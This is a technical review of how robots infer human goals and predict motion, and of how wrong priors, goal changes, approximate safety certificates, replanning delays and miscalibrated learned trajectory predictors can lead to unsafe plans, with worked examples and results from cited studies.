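Bajcsy and colleagues use discrete steps of length Δt, so that a function f(z, u) gives the joint state one observation later. They pick a hypothetical true value λ* and define a target set that contains every joint state with b(λ*) ≥ 0.9, wherever the person is standing. The function l(z) measures the distance to this set and is zero or negative inside it. A Bellman recursion, the standard method for solving a problem of many steps from the last one backwards, then runs from the end of the time horizon T:

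V^T(z) = l(z)

V^t(z) = min { l(z), min over u of V^(t+Δt)(f(z, u)) }

If V^t(z) is zero or less, some sequence of headings brings the belief into the target set between times t and T. The time to learn from a starting state z⁰ is the shortest remaining time in which the belief can reach that set, which is the smallest t for which V^(T−t)(z⁰) ≤ 0. The inner minimum gives the best-case time, when the person always picks the heading that helps the robot most. Replacing it with a maximum gives the worst-case time, when the person always picks the least helpful heading.

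The worst case depends on which headings the calculation allows. If it allows all of them, a person with the goal g₂ can walk straight at g₁, and the robot will never learn that the goal is g₂. Bajcsy and colleagues consider this possible but very conservative. For most purposes they allow only actions whose probability under the true value, P(u | x; λ*), is at least an action threshold δ.

In the two-goal room, a δ of 0.35 per radian admits headings up to 39 degrees on either side of the direct line to g₂. From the prior of 0.01 on g₂, the best case is then two observations and the worst case 25. The most informative of these headings is 39 degrees from the direct line, on the side away from g₁. It adds 3.7 to the log-odds, compared with 2 for the direct line. Raising δ to 0.45 cuts the worst case to seven observations. If δ is below 0.31, walking straight ahead is also admitted, and the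 worst-case time becomes infinite because that heading adds nothing to the log-odds. The worst-case time is therefore finite only if the designer excludes the most ambiguous headings, and the guarantee fails for anyone who takes one of them.

Bajcsy and colleagues found similar extremes when they computed paths through a living room with two possible destinations. The simulated person who revealed the goal fastest began by moving sharply to one side instead of taking the direct path, and the one who concealed it longest walked in zigzags.

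### Recognising a straight walker

Bansal and colleagues computed the best-case and worst-case times for a robot to decide whether a person is walking straight ahead or in random directions. A straight walker's headings have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and a random walker's are uniform over the full circle. The robot starts with a belief of 0.1 that the person is walking straight and has to reach 0.9. This takes 3.2 seconds in the best case and 11.2 seconds in the worst.

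In the best case, the person walks exactly straight. In the worst case, the person keeps to the least likely heading that the 0.3 threshold allows. Bansal and colleagues give this heading as 15 degrees, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density already falls to 0.3 at about 13 degrees. At 15 degrees it is 0.13, less than the random walker's 0.16, so that heading would count as evidence against a straight walker. The published angle may have been rounded.

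These times depend on γ. If k is zero and the heading is constant, the belief equation gives 2.4/γ seconds in the best case and 7.2/γ in the worst. Their ratio is 3, reasonably close to the reported 3.5. A best case of 3.2 seconds corresponds to a γ of about 0.74, or roughly three observations every four seconds. A γ of 10 would shorten the two times to about 0.24 and 0.72 seconds, but only if headings a tenth of a second apart were independent evidence, which they rarely are.

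### A starting value instead of a prior

Some robots keep a single estimate of the parameter rather than a belief over several values, so the initial estimate serves as the prior. Bajcsy and colleagues analysed a learner that estimates how a person weighs reaching a goal against avoiding obstacles. The weight on obstacles, w, lies between 0 and 1, and the weight on the goal is 1 − w. After each observation, the learner shifts its estimate in the direction that makes the observed action more probable, a method called gradient ascent.

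Starting from w = 0.9, the learner needed about 4.7 seconds to reach an estimate of w = 0.1, which means the person cared mainly about the goal. Starting from w = 0.25, it could reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds. Both times are minimums that assume the person behaves in the most informative way possible, so the robot may take longer.

The difference comes from the layout of the room. Obstacles block the person's direct path, so even someone who cares only about reaching the goal has to walk around them at first, which looks like a preference for avoiding obstacles. A learner that starts by assuming this preference gets misleading evidence for it. The same prior could do better in an open room, so a designer would have to repeat the analysis for each layout and each entrance.

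### How long the robot should guard against both goals

A planner can use the worst-case time as a waiting period. Until it has passed, the robot avoids the routes to both goals, and afterwards it avoids only the routes that its belief still supports. The period has to be long enough whichever goal is true, so it should be the longer of the two goals' worst-case times. Bansal and colleagues give it as the minimum of the two, which is probably a slip, because they then say that the robot will know the true behaviour after the period ends.

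With a prior of 0.99 on g₁, the time to learn g₁ is zero, because the belief in g₁ exceeds 0.9 before the robot sees a step. Learning g₂ takes up to 25 observations at a δ of 0.35. If the robot used the minimum of these two times, it would stop guarding against g₂ immediately, although the person may be going there. Bajcsy and colleagues use the maximum, as the safety argument requires. In their simulated junction, the planner that waited this long kept more distance on average than one that committed earlier.

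*Deception Game* (2023) calculates safety using a game in which the other party's actions affect both the physical positions and the robot's uncertainty. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) continues this work with a simulated car and a person crossing a road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The car prepares for a type of person only while it gives that type a probability of at least 0.2. A simulated adversary learned to move in ways that kept the two probabilities nearly equal, so the car could not identify the type in time.

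A confident wrong prior puts the person's true type below the cut-off, so the robot disregards it, whereas an even belief keeps both types above the cut-off. With the same cut-off in the two-goal room, a robot that starts with a probability of 0.01 for g₂ would disregard g₂ until it observes the second heading straight at g₂, or the fifth heading if the person leans 15 degrees. Hu therefore focuses safety verification on joint states where the inference is likely to be reliable.

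### People who change their goal

If a person can change goals, what a robot has correctly learned about the old goal may become a bad prior for predicting what the person does next. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and observes the person heading straight at g₁ 20 times, which brings the log-odds of g₁ to 40. If the person then turns and walks straight at g₂, the robot needs 22 more observations to reach a belief of 0.90 in g₂. At ten observations a second, it predicts the wrong destination for about two seconds.

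A common remedy is to assume that the goal may change between observations with a small probability h. Research on how people and animals make decisions provides the exact rule for two alternatives, in Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, and in the review by Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*. Before adding a new observation to the log-odds y, the observer replaces y with

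log [ ((1 − h)e^y + h) / (h e^y + 1 − h) ]

At h = 0, this leaves y unchanged. At h = 0.5, it gives zero, so only the latest observation counts. For any h between these values, the result stays below log[(1 − h)/h] however large y is. The other goal therefore always has a probability of at least h when the next observation arrives.

In the belief equation, this correction belongs in the drift term. For two goals and a rate of change ν in both directions, k(b) = ν(1 − 2b), which pulls the belief towards an even split. The correction also lets the belief in a goal rise from a prior of zero, provided the goal is on the list. With h = 0.01, four headings straight at g₂ raise the belief in it from zero to above 0.90.

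| Probability of a change per observation (h) | Highest belief in g₁ if the person walks straight at it | Highest belief in g₁ if the person leans 15° towards it | Observations to reach 0.90 for g₂ after a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.963 | 0.81 | 2 |

Raising h from 0 to 0.01 brings most of the benefit. Larger values save only another observation or two and limit how certain the robot can become. At h = 0.2, the robot's belief in g₁ never reaches 0.90 if the person leans steadily towards g₁ by 15 degrees. The time to learn is then infinite, and a planner that waits for that belief has to guard against both goals throughout. Glaze and colleagues likewise find that noticing changes conflicts most with identifying a steady signal when the evidence is weak.

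When changes of intention are rare, predictors of this type can still become more certain of a pedestrian's intention as observations accumulate. At h = 0.01, the belief can reach 0.998, so Ferguson and colleagues' objection that such predictors cannot become more certain is too strong in this case. But the right h is hard to know. *Modeling and Inferring Human Intents and Latent Functional Objects for Trajectory Prediction* (2016) reports that people in its surveillance videos changed their intention about once each on average, and its model allows a single change per person. At ten observations a second, one change in a 20-second walk would correspond to an h of about 0.005, whereas h = 0.2 would mean a new goal every half second on average.

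Working systems nevertheless use such values. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition*, set the probability that an operator steering a remote robot changes goal to 0.2 per time step. They tested the method in simulation with four experienced operators, who changed their goal in three of the four scenarios. It recognised the intended goal more accurately than two earlier methods, but one of these models goal changes in a similar way, so the comparison does not show how much allowing for such changes contributed. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) also uses a fixed probability that a person working with a robot keeps the same intention from one step to the next.

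Smoothing the belief is a weaker measure. Genua and colleagues give the previous belief a weight of 0.2 in each update, which damps the response to noisy observations. But the new belief in a goal is still a multiple of the old one, so a belief close to zero takes many observations to recover, and a belief of exactly zero never recovers. This matters for their remote arm because the system takes over more of the steering as the belief becomes more certain.

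Ferguson and colleagues instead let the belief become nearly certain and look for signs that the person has changed course. Their algorithm compares the person's most recent positions, typically 10 to 20 of them, with the motion patterns it has learned. If none of the patterns that fit these positions also fitted before, it resets the priors. If no known pattern fits, it extrapolates the person's velocity until one does, so it can also make predictions for someone who walks to an unlisted window. The delay now depends on how many positions the algorithm compares, and at ten observations a second, 10 to 20 positions span one to two seconds. A reset also returns the robot to its initial prior, so if that prior strongly favours g₁ and the person has just turned towards g₂, new observations have to outweigh it again.

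## How a wrong prediction becomes an unsafe plan

A wrong prediction causes harm only when the robot acts on it. Fisac and colleagues' planner searches for the path to the robot's goal that minimizes a combination of distance and time, among paths whose collision probability stays within a limit. It calculates that probability from the human model, so an error in the model changes which paths the robot is allowed to take.

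### What the limit leaves out

In the earlier example, the person walks straight to the window midway between g₁ and g₂, while the robot's belief stays at 0.5 for each listed goal. After two seconds the person is 1.2 metres straight ahead. Fisac and colleagues count it as a collision if the quadcopter is inside a square with sides of 30 centimetres centred on the person. The two predicted clouds together put less than 0.01 per cent of their probability inside that square (calculated from the widths given earlier). This is below the planner's limit of 1 per cent, so the planner would accept a path that takes the quadcopter to exactly the person's position at that moment, even though a collision is certain.

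A stricter limit of 0.1 per cent would also allow this path. Lowering the limit widens the margin around each cloud, which helps if the model is roughly right. But an overconfident model gives the person's true route such a low probability that a limit strict enough to cover it would also bar the robot from most of the room.

Safety also depends on whether the designer applies the threshold to single positions or to the whole area of a possible collision. Suppose the robot's only information is the person's speed, and it spreads the probability evenly over the disc of 4.5 square metres that the person can reach in two seconds. On a grid of 10-centimetre cells, each cell receives about 0.2 per cent. With a state threshold ε of 1 per cent, the predicted set is empty, so the robot avoids nothing even though its prediction is at its most uncertain. A planner that adds up the probability over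 the 30-centimetre square where a collision could happen gets 2 per cent and rejects the path.

In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) have their robot keep half a metre away from every grid cell where the predicted probability of finding the person is at least 5 per cent. Their human model gives half the probability to deliberate actions and, to allow for random behaviour, spreads the other half evenly over 25 possible actions, so each random action gets 2 per cent. If the 25 actions lead to different cells, the 5 per cent limit excludes every random action from the first step of the prediction, and only the half-metre margin protects a person who takes one.

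### Why the search favours understated risks

The planner always takes the best-scoring path within the risk limit, so errors in the predicted risk do not cancel out. If the model overstates a path's risk, the planner discards the path and the robot loses some time. If the model understates the risk, a path the planner should have discarded stays in the search, and the robot will use it if it scores better than the others.

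More candidate paths make this worse. Suppose 20 shortcuts each carry a true collision risk of 5 per cent, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly estimating any one shortcut's risk as below the 1 per cent limit. If the mistakes are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one shortcut passes, and the planner will choose it because it is short. Neighbouring paths usually share the same error, so the real figure would be lower, but a search that compares many paths still tends to choose one whose risk the model has underestimated.

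In the two-goal room, the error is systematic. The strip of floor between the two clouds is the shortest permitted path for a robot coming from the opposite side, and it is also a person's path to the window. In the collision that Bansal and colleagues reported, the person was on this middle route.

### A certificate with two halves

Fisac and colleagues attach a "probabilistic safety certificate" to each planned path. It has to cover both the robot's deviations from that path and the uncertainty in the person's future position.

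FaSTrack (short for "fast and safe tracking") deals with the robot's own error in following its plan. A planner that has to work in real time usually treats a quadcopter as a point that can change velocity instantly, but the real machine has inertia, must tilt to accelerate and drifts in the wind. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes in advance how far the machine can stray from the plan. It models tracking as a game between two players, an approach that *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) summarises. The controller tries to keep the tracking error, the difference between the real and planned positions, small, while an opponent picks the planned movements that are hardest to follow and the worst disturbances within set limits. The solution gives a feedback controller and a set E that the error never leaves. For the small quadcopter, E is a box around the planned position.

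This bound is the same for every path the planner proposes, so the robot can replan without recomputing it. However, the bound depends on the assumed limits on the disturbances, and the later version of the work, *FaSTrack* (2021), leaves sensing errors to future research.

The planner enlarges the collision square by the size of E and adds up the probability that the human model assigns to the person being inside it. Fisac and colleagues prove that the probability of a collision at that moment is no greater than this sum. The proof allows for the worst tracking error, but it takes the distribution of the person's position from the human model. In the window example, allowing for 10 centimetres of tracking error on every side enlarges the 30-centimetre square to 50 centimetres. This raises the modelled probability to about 0.05 per cent, still a twentieth of the limit.

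The certificate therefore applies only to a person who behaves as the human model describes. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that any theoretical guarantee is tied to its model, but in their introduction they promise paths that are collision-free with arbitrarily high probability, without mentioning this condition. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018), a follow-up with several robots and people, states that overall safety depends on the quality of the predictions and on how the robots plan around them.

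### One moment in place of the whole path

The certificate has a second gap, which remains even if the human model is right. The quantity that should stay below the limit is the probability of a collision at any time during the path. Computing it exactly means considering every route the person might take, which is too slow for real-time planning. Fisac and colleagues replace it with the largest probability at any single moment:

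P(collision on the path) ≈ max over τ of P(person in the collision area at time τ)

The highest collision probability at any single moment can never exceed the risk of the whole path, because a collision at that moment is only one of the ways to collide. Consider a two-second path checked at 20 moments, each with a collision probability of 1 per cent. If all 20 probabilities refer to the same event, such as the person standing still on the robot's route, the path's risk is 1 per cent. If the collisions are independent, the risk is 18 per cent, and if each would happen on a different route the person might take, it is 20 per cent. The planner calculates 1 per cent in all three cases and accepts the path.

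People move continuously, so the collision risks at neighbouring moments are far from independent. If each possible collision lasted for five of the 20 moments, the path would have about four separate chances of a collision, and the total risk would be near 4 per cent. Fisac and colleagues reject the assumption of independence as unrealistic and too conservative, but concede that their own approximation "will err on the side of optimism". They argue that this is acceptable because the robot keeps replanning, so it can leave a path that once looked safe as the estimated risk rises.

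### Replanning with an outdated belief

Replanning works as a defence when the predictions improve before the robot and the person meet. A new plan corrects the old mistake only if the robot's belief about the person has changed, which can take seconds. Until then, the robot keeps planning from the same wrong belief as it gets closer to the person.

Bajcsy and colleagues computed how soon a robot that monitors its confidence in its model could detect that a person was not behaving as modelled. In their simulation, the person was in a bookshop and the robot predicted that they would walk to the door. The robot started with equal probabilities that its model was reliable or unreliable, and it observed the person every 0.45 seconds. It needed two to six observations, or 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, to reach a probability of 0.9 that the model was unreliable. These best-case times assume that the person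 moves in the most revealing way possible. Detection was slow in cramped corners, where every free direction could lead to the door, and a prior that favoured the model made it slower still.

A robot that replans every 50 to 300 milliseconds would produce between three and 54 plans before reaching that level of certainty. Its belief changes during the delay, so the later plans may already be more careful, but replanning often adds no evidence beyond what the person's movements have already provided. The coffee-spill test by Fisac and colleagues supports this. All the robots in the test replanned, yet those with a fixed model confidence came closer to the person than the one that adjusted it.

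The distance lost is the delay multiplied by the closing speed. Suppose a person walks at 1 metre per second towards a robot that drives at 0.6 metres per second. They close at 1.6 metres per second, so two seconds of wrong belief use up 3.2 metres. Two seconds is roughly the delay calculated earlier for a person who changes goal after the robot has become certain of the old one. At the same closing speed, the bookshop's best-case times of 0.9 and 2.72 seconds would use up 1.4 and 4.4 metres. Even with the quadcopter, which flies at no more than 0.25 metres per second, two seconds would use up to 2.5 metres in a room 3.66 metres wide. The robot needs further distance to brake or turn.

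At road speeds, the same delay can determine whether a car stops in time. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a car crossing a junction at 21 metres per second, with right of way, when another driver sets off too early from a stop line. The predictor expected that driver to stay put, partly because the surrounding cars were waiting. A version that lowered its confidence in the predictor as soon as the other car moved detected the danger 47.8 metres before the line. The version without this check detected it at 5.83 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. At 21 metres per second, a car covers the 42 metres between those points in two seconds. Stopping at the line from 47.8 metres takes firm braking, at 4.6 metres per second squared, while stopping from 5.83 metres would take a deceleration of almost four times gravity, which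 is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

Replanning also works only if a safe path still exists when the robot's belief finally changes. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh point out that this is hard to ensure for any planner that allows a collision probability above zero, because a path that stays within the allowed probability now may lead to a position from which every path exceeds it.

### Committing too early at a junction

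Bajcsy and colleagues tested this kind of trap in their simulated left turn at a junction. The robot car used contingency planning. Its path began with a shared section that avoided both of the approaching driver's possible routes, then split into two branches that each avoided only one. The planner weighted each branch by the robot's belief in the corresponding manoeuvre. If a wrong prior gives the driver's true manoeuvre a low probability, a collision on that manoeuvre's branch has little effect on how the planner shapes the shared section.

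One version split after 0.33 seconds, a time the team picked by hand. The robot gets fewer than four observations in that time. A second version split only after the worst-case time to learn. A third planner guarded against both manoeuvres throughout. The team varied the starting speeds of both cars, the driver's true manoeuvre and the prior.

| Planner | Prior | Mean closest distance between the cars | Mean distance left to the robot's goal |
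|---|---|---|---|
| Always guards against both | not used | 0.73 m (0.95) | 6.88 m (1.14) |
| Commits after 0.33 s | correct | 0.19 m (0.21) | 5.13 m (1.89) |
| Commits after 0.33 s | uniform | −0.76 m (1.19) | 6.10 m (0.79) |
| Commits after 0.33 s | incorrect | −1.55 m (0.99) | 5.13 m (1.89) |
| Waits for the worst-case time | correct | 0.58 m (0.77) | 2.33 m (2.29) |
| Waits for the worst-case time | uniform | 0.55 m (0.77) | 3.42 m (3.13) |
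| Waits for the worst-case time | incorrect | 0.54 m (0.88) | 5.25 m (2.88) |

Standard deviations are in brackets, and a negative distance means the cars overlapped. When the robot committed early, whether it crashed depended on the prior. The distance left to the goal and its standard deviation were the same for the correct and the incorrect prior, as one would expect if the robot followed its prior and the few observations did not affect its choice.

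When the robot waited, an incorrect prior barely reduced its clearance (0.54 metres instead of 0.58), but the robot ended 5.25 metres from its goal instead of 2.33. It still made more progress than the planner that always guarded against both manoeuvres.

The average clearances do not show that every run was free of contact, because the standard deviation of the closest distance is larger than the mean for the waiting planner and for the planner that always guarded against both manoeuvres. Bajcsy and colleagues chose the early split to demonstrate the danger of an uninformed choice, and a better hand-picked time might have worked well. The simulated drivers always followed one of the two modelled manoeuvres, so the experiment tests a wrong prior but does not show that waiting would protect the robot from a driver who does something else, such as stopping in the middle of the junction.

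### Predictions too wide to plan through

Widening a robot's predictions to correct overconfidence can also cause failure, by leaving the robot too little free space to move. One walker's full reachable set soon fills a small room, and a crowd's sets fill the space even faster. If people are scattered randomly, with one per square metre, and walk at 0.6 metres per second, their full reachable sets cover about 68 per cent of the floor after one second and 99 per cent after two.

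In 2010, Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the result as the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, says it occurs when the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a usable path typically exists. One cause is an "uncertainty explosion". A simple predictor that extrapolates each person's velocity adds uncertainty at every step, and without new measurements to correct it, the predicted areas keep growing. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), these overly conservative predictions together block all the robot's possible movements.

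A frozen robot can still be unsafe. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot swerved so far to make way for people that it hit a wall, while the people around it were passing between one another.

Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's future path exactly, so narrower predictions would not have solved the problem. Each person occupies some floor at each moment, so every additional person can only take options away from the robot. In a fixed area, the best remaining path gets worse without limit as the crowd grows, and uncertainty about people's paths makes it worse still. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to force a long detour. People get through such crowds by making room for each other. A planner ignores this if it assumes, as Fisac and colleagues do, that nobody reacts to the robot.

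Trautman therefore predicted the movements of the robot and the people jointly, with a model in which everyone adjusts a little to avoid everyone else. He tested it in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the full version, which also allowed for several possible goals per person, performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used reactive method, the dynamic window approach, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. All the runs took place in one hall where overhead cameras tracked the pedestrians, so they give little evidence of how well the method works with a robot's own, more limited view.

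Modelling cooperation frees the robot, but it adds another assumption about people that can be wrong. Someone looking at a phone, for example, may not make room. Trautman expects the evidence to outweigh the assumption as the robot draws near, and reports that his robot did steer around people who would not yield. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's robot estimates from a person's movements whether they will keep clear of it. In their head-on test with a real robot, its squared distance from its goal, summed over time, was 62 per cent higher when the person took no notice of it. The system ran at two cycles per second, so if the person walks at 0.5 metres per second and the robot drives at its limit of 0.3, the gap between them shrinks by 40 centimetres between cycles.

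## The same errors in predictors learned from data

Most current trajectory predictors for self-driving cars, and many for robots that move among pedestrians, are neural networks trained on recordings of real movement. Such a network usually has no explicit prior or formula for P(u | x; λ) that a designer could check. Instead, the frequencies of manoeuvres in the recordings act as the prior, and the form of the network's output, together with the training loss, acts as the observation model.

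### From a recorded track to several weighted futures

Like a typical trajectory predictor, the network in *GC-GAT* (2025) takes the recent positions of the road users in a scene and a description of the static surroundings, and returns K possible future trajectories for a vehicle. K is often six, and many networks also attach a probability to each trajectory. The K trajectories correspond to g₁ and g₂ in the two-goal room, since each represents something the driver may do, such as going straight or turning left.

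A common training method picks the output m that lies closest to the trajectory the driver really took, and adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log p_m − log f_m(recorded trajectory)

Here p_m is the probability the network assigns to output m, and f_m is a probability density around that output, often a Gaussian. The term with p_m trains the probabilities, and the term with f_m trains the positions and their spread.

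A recording of a driver contains only one future, even if the driver who went straight on might have turned. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), networks trained on such data often return near-duplicate trajectories with nearly equal scores. These duplicates can mislead a planner. For example, if a network splits an 18 per cent chance of a left turn among three near-identical trajectories of 6 per cent each, a planner that ignores trajectories below 10 per cent will ignore the left turn.

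### Manoeuvre frequencies as a prior

Suppose drivers turn left in 5 of every 100 recordings with the same input. If the network gives the left turn a probability p, the average of −log p_m is −0.05 log p − 0.95 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.05. Training therefore pushes the network to reproduce the frequencies in its data. These probabilities are right as long as drivers turn left as often where the robot works as they do in the recordings.

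A network has a wrong prior when people's actions are more or less frequent where it is used than in its training data. Suppose a network is trained on roads where 2 per cent of drivers turn left, and a car slows down in a way that is ten times as common among drivers who turn left as among the rest. By Bayes' rule, the network should give a left turn a probability of 17 per cent. At a junction where 20 per cent of drivers turn left, the correct probability given the same evidence is 71 per cent.

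A robot that updates a belief about a person over time can outweigh such a prior by observing the person for longer. A network of this kind uses only a fixed window of past movement, 3.2 seconds in a common pedestrian benchmark, and each new prediction starts again from the training frequencies. Adding a map to the input can reduce the problem, because the network can then learn different frequencies for turning lanes and through lanes.

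Driving data contain far more straight driving than turning. In *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026), a filter estimated the current manoeuvre of each vehicle in nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The mean probabilities were 0.54 for constant velocity, 0.28 for accelerating or braking and 0.18 for turning.

The rarer manoeuvres are also harder to predict. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a simple predictor that extrapolates the velocity of each vehicle in the nuScenes dataset. Turning raised the 90th percentile of its final position error from 20.2 to 29.7 metres. Learned networks have uneven errors too. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the errors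 of several networks on three driving datasets fell into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 5.9 to 42.3 per cent of the total, depending on the network and the data.

### A manoeuvre that the recordings lack

If a manoeuvre never occurs in the training data, its prior is in effect close to zero, like that of the unlisted window. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) keeps every prediction inside the convex hull of the training trajectories, so each is a weighted average of recorded ones. This prevents many implausible predictions, but it also entirely rules out a turn sharper than any in the recordings. The MTR network instead searches around anchors, which are typical endpoints found by clustering the training trajectories. It has no anchors near places where no recorded trajectory ended.

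*HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested MTR on 17.5 hours of drone video from six sites in Taiwan. Scooters outnumber cars there and make hook turns, in which a rider turning left first crosses the junction on the right-hand side. Its error measure is close to one used in *RetroMotion* (2025), the endpoint distance in metres plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the trajectory concerned. After training on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by cars in the United States, MTR had an error of 8.69 for two-wheelers and 3.64 for vehicles. After training on the Taiwanese data, the errors were 1.16 and 0.83. The penalty (1 − p)² never exceeds 1, so nearly all of the 8.69 is distance, and the measure is a weak test of whether the probabilities were right.

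Predictors of whole-body movement show a similar effect. Bourached, Griffiths and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Model-Enhanced Human Motion Prediction*, trained a network only on people walking. When it predicted joint angles 400 milliseconds ahead, its error was 0.65 for walking and averaged 1.27 for 14 other actions, such as eating and smoking. Adding a generative component, meant to make the network more robust, lowered that average only to 1.21.

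### The training loss as an observation model

Over many recordings, the average of −log f equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p₀ ‖ f) between real behaviour and the network's output, plus a constant that training cannot change. Training therefore favours the distribution closest to p₀ among those the network can express, just as a robot's belief converges to the goal on its list that best fits the person's behaviour, even if none of the options is correct.

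Suppose a network describes a car's sideways position with a single Gaussian. In the data, 95 per cent of cars stay in their lane, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and 5 per cent turn and end up about 10 metres to the side with the same scatter. The Gaussian with the lowest loss has a mean of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 2.2 metres. Its one-standard-deviation range should contain 68 per cent of the cars and its three-standard-deviation range 99.7 per cent, but both contain 95 per cent. The Gaussian is too wide for the cars that stay in their lane and far too narrow for those that turn. It gives a probability of only 0.007 per cent to positions within a metre of where the turning cars go, so a planner with a 1 per cent limit would treat that place as free.

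Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, found this pattern in predictions of pedestrians. They used ETH and UCY, two datasets of filmed pedestrians, and counted how often the true position fell inside the regions that the networks predicted. They then trained the same networks with a new loss that penalises position errors and any difference between these counts and the correct ones. The results for Social-LSTM, a network that takes neighbouring pedestrians into account, averaged over four scenes, were:

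| Region around the predicted position | Should contain | Contained, likelihood loss | Contained, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 54% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 89% | 94% |

With the likelihood loss, 11 per cent of positions fell outside a region that should miss only 1 per cent. If a planner relies on this region, people will therefore be outside it about ten times as often as the planner's designer intended. The new loss roughly halves this excess.

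Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues blame the likelihood loss, but *DD-MDN* (2026) defends it as a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. The two positions are compatible because the guarantee requires a network that can express the true distribution and enough data to find it. A single Gaussian often cannot express that distribution, and *DD-MDN* removes part of the mismatch by combining several. Small datasets do not meet the data requirement. An overfitted network learns a small spread because its errors on the training data are small, but its errors on new people are larger. In the small ETH scene, where the team reports overfitting, the outer region contained only 82 per cent of positions.

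The probabilities of whole manoeuvres need calibration too. When a network gives a left turn a probability of 10 per cent, drivers should turn left about a tenth of the time. The network in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) estimates both these probabilities and how certain they are, so it can distinguish an even split based on ample evidence from one based on almost none. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes calibration as far less studied than uncertainty in general, and reports that current systems often underestimate their uncertainty in novel or interactive scenes.

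### New junctions, cities and sensors

A good score on nuScenes does not show that a network will work in a new city, because the standard protocol uses both Boston and Singapore for training and testing, as *CityGen* (2026) points out. The velocity-extrapolating predictor had almost the same 90th-percentile error in both cities, 23.9 metres in one and 23.7 in the other. That predictor learns nothing from either city, so the result shows only that vehicles depart from constant velocity by similar amounts in both.

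Networks learn details specific to their training sites. When Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the same Taiwanese sites, MTR had an error of 0.44 and Wayformer, another leading network, 0.75. Testing at sites that were not in the training data raised the errors to 1.17 and 1.53. Training on the morning rush and testing before noon changed the errors by no more than 5 per cent. The team says MTR is more sensitive to a change of site because its anchors come from the training sites.

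Calibration can deteriorate more than accuracy when a predictor is used in a new scene. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained DSTIGCN, a recent pedestrian predictor, on three scenes and tested it on the fourth. Its average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and true positions, was 0.62 metres, compared with 0.56 when it was trained and tested in the same scene. Its calibration error, the average gap between the share of people a region should contain and the share it did, rose from 0.11 to 0.20. Their loss function reduced the calibration error in the new scene to 0.15, still well above the 0.06 it achieved in familiar scenes.

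The effect of changing the sensor is harder to isolate. MTR had an error of 26.49 on Waymo data after training on the Taiwanese drone data, and 2.28 after training on Waymo data. Giving MTR the test dataset's anchors still left a large gap, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difference in viewpoint. Drones record complete tracks, whereas a car's sensors lose people behind other vehicles. However, the datasets also differ in country and mix of road users.

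Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, give a reason to doubt that the sensor explains most of the gap. They trained a network on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23. Errors were generally larger when the two datasets were farther apart in a learned summary of their scenes (rank correlation 0.81), and several drone datasets were close to datasets recorded from cars. Separating the effect of the sensor from that of the traffic would take recordings of the same traffic from both a drone and a car.

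### Noisy input tracks

A learned predictor also depends on the accuracy of the positions it receives. Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni (2026) measured this in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a simulated human arm that reached for one of three targets. They trained one set of networks on clean movements and another on a mixture of clean movements and movements with 10 or 30 per cent added noise. The average error of the predicted joint angles was 0.01 to 0.04 radians with clean data and 0.20 to 0.31 radians (11 to 18 degrees) with the mixture.

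The noise also made the classifier worse at inferring the target. For reaches from the starting pose, accuracy fell from 95 to 66 per cent, and nearly all the loss came from target B. The classifier recognised only 15 per cent of the reaches to B, though it was always right when it predicted B. In the other 85 per cent of reaches to B, a robot relying on it would have kept clear of the wrong target. Noise also delayed recognition. When the classifier was given a growing part of each movement, it reached its best accuracy after about 230 of 251 samples instead of 170, which leaves a robot little time to move away.

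Accuracy did not fall for every starting point. It stayed at 100 per cent for reaches that began at A and rose from 61 to 80 per cent for those that began at C. The noise was artificial, and the second set of networks were trained and tested on the same kind of noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a network trained on clean tracks performs when its sensors get worse, or how large the effect is for pedestrians and cars.

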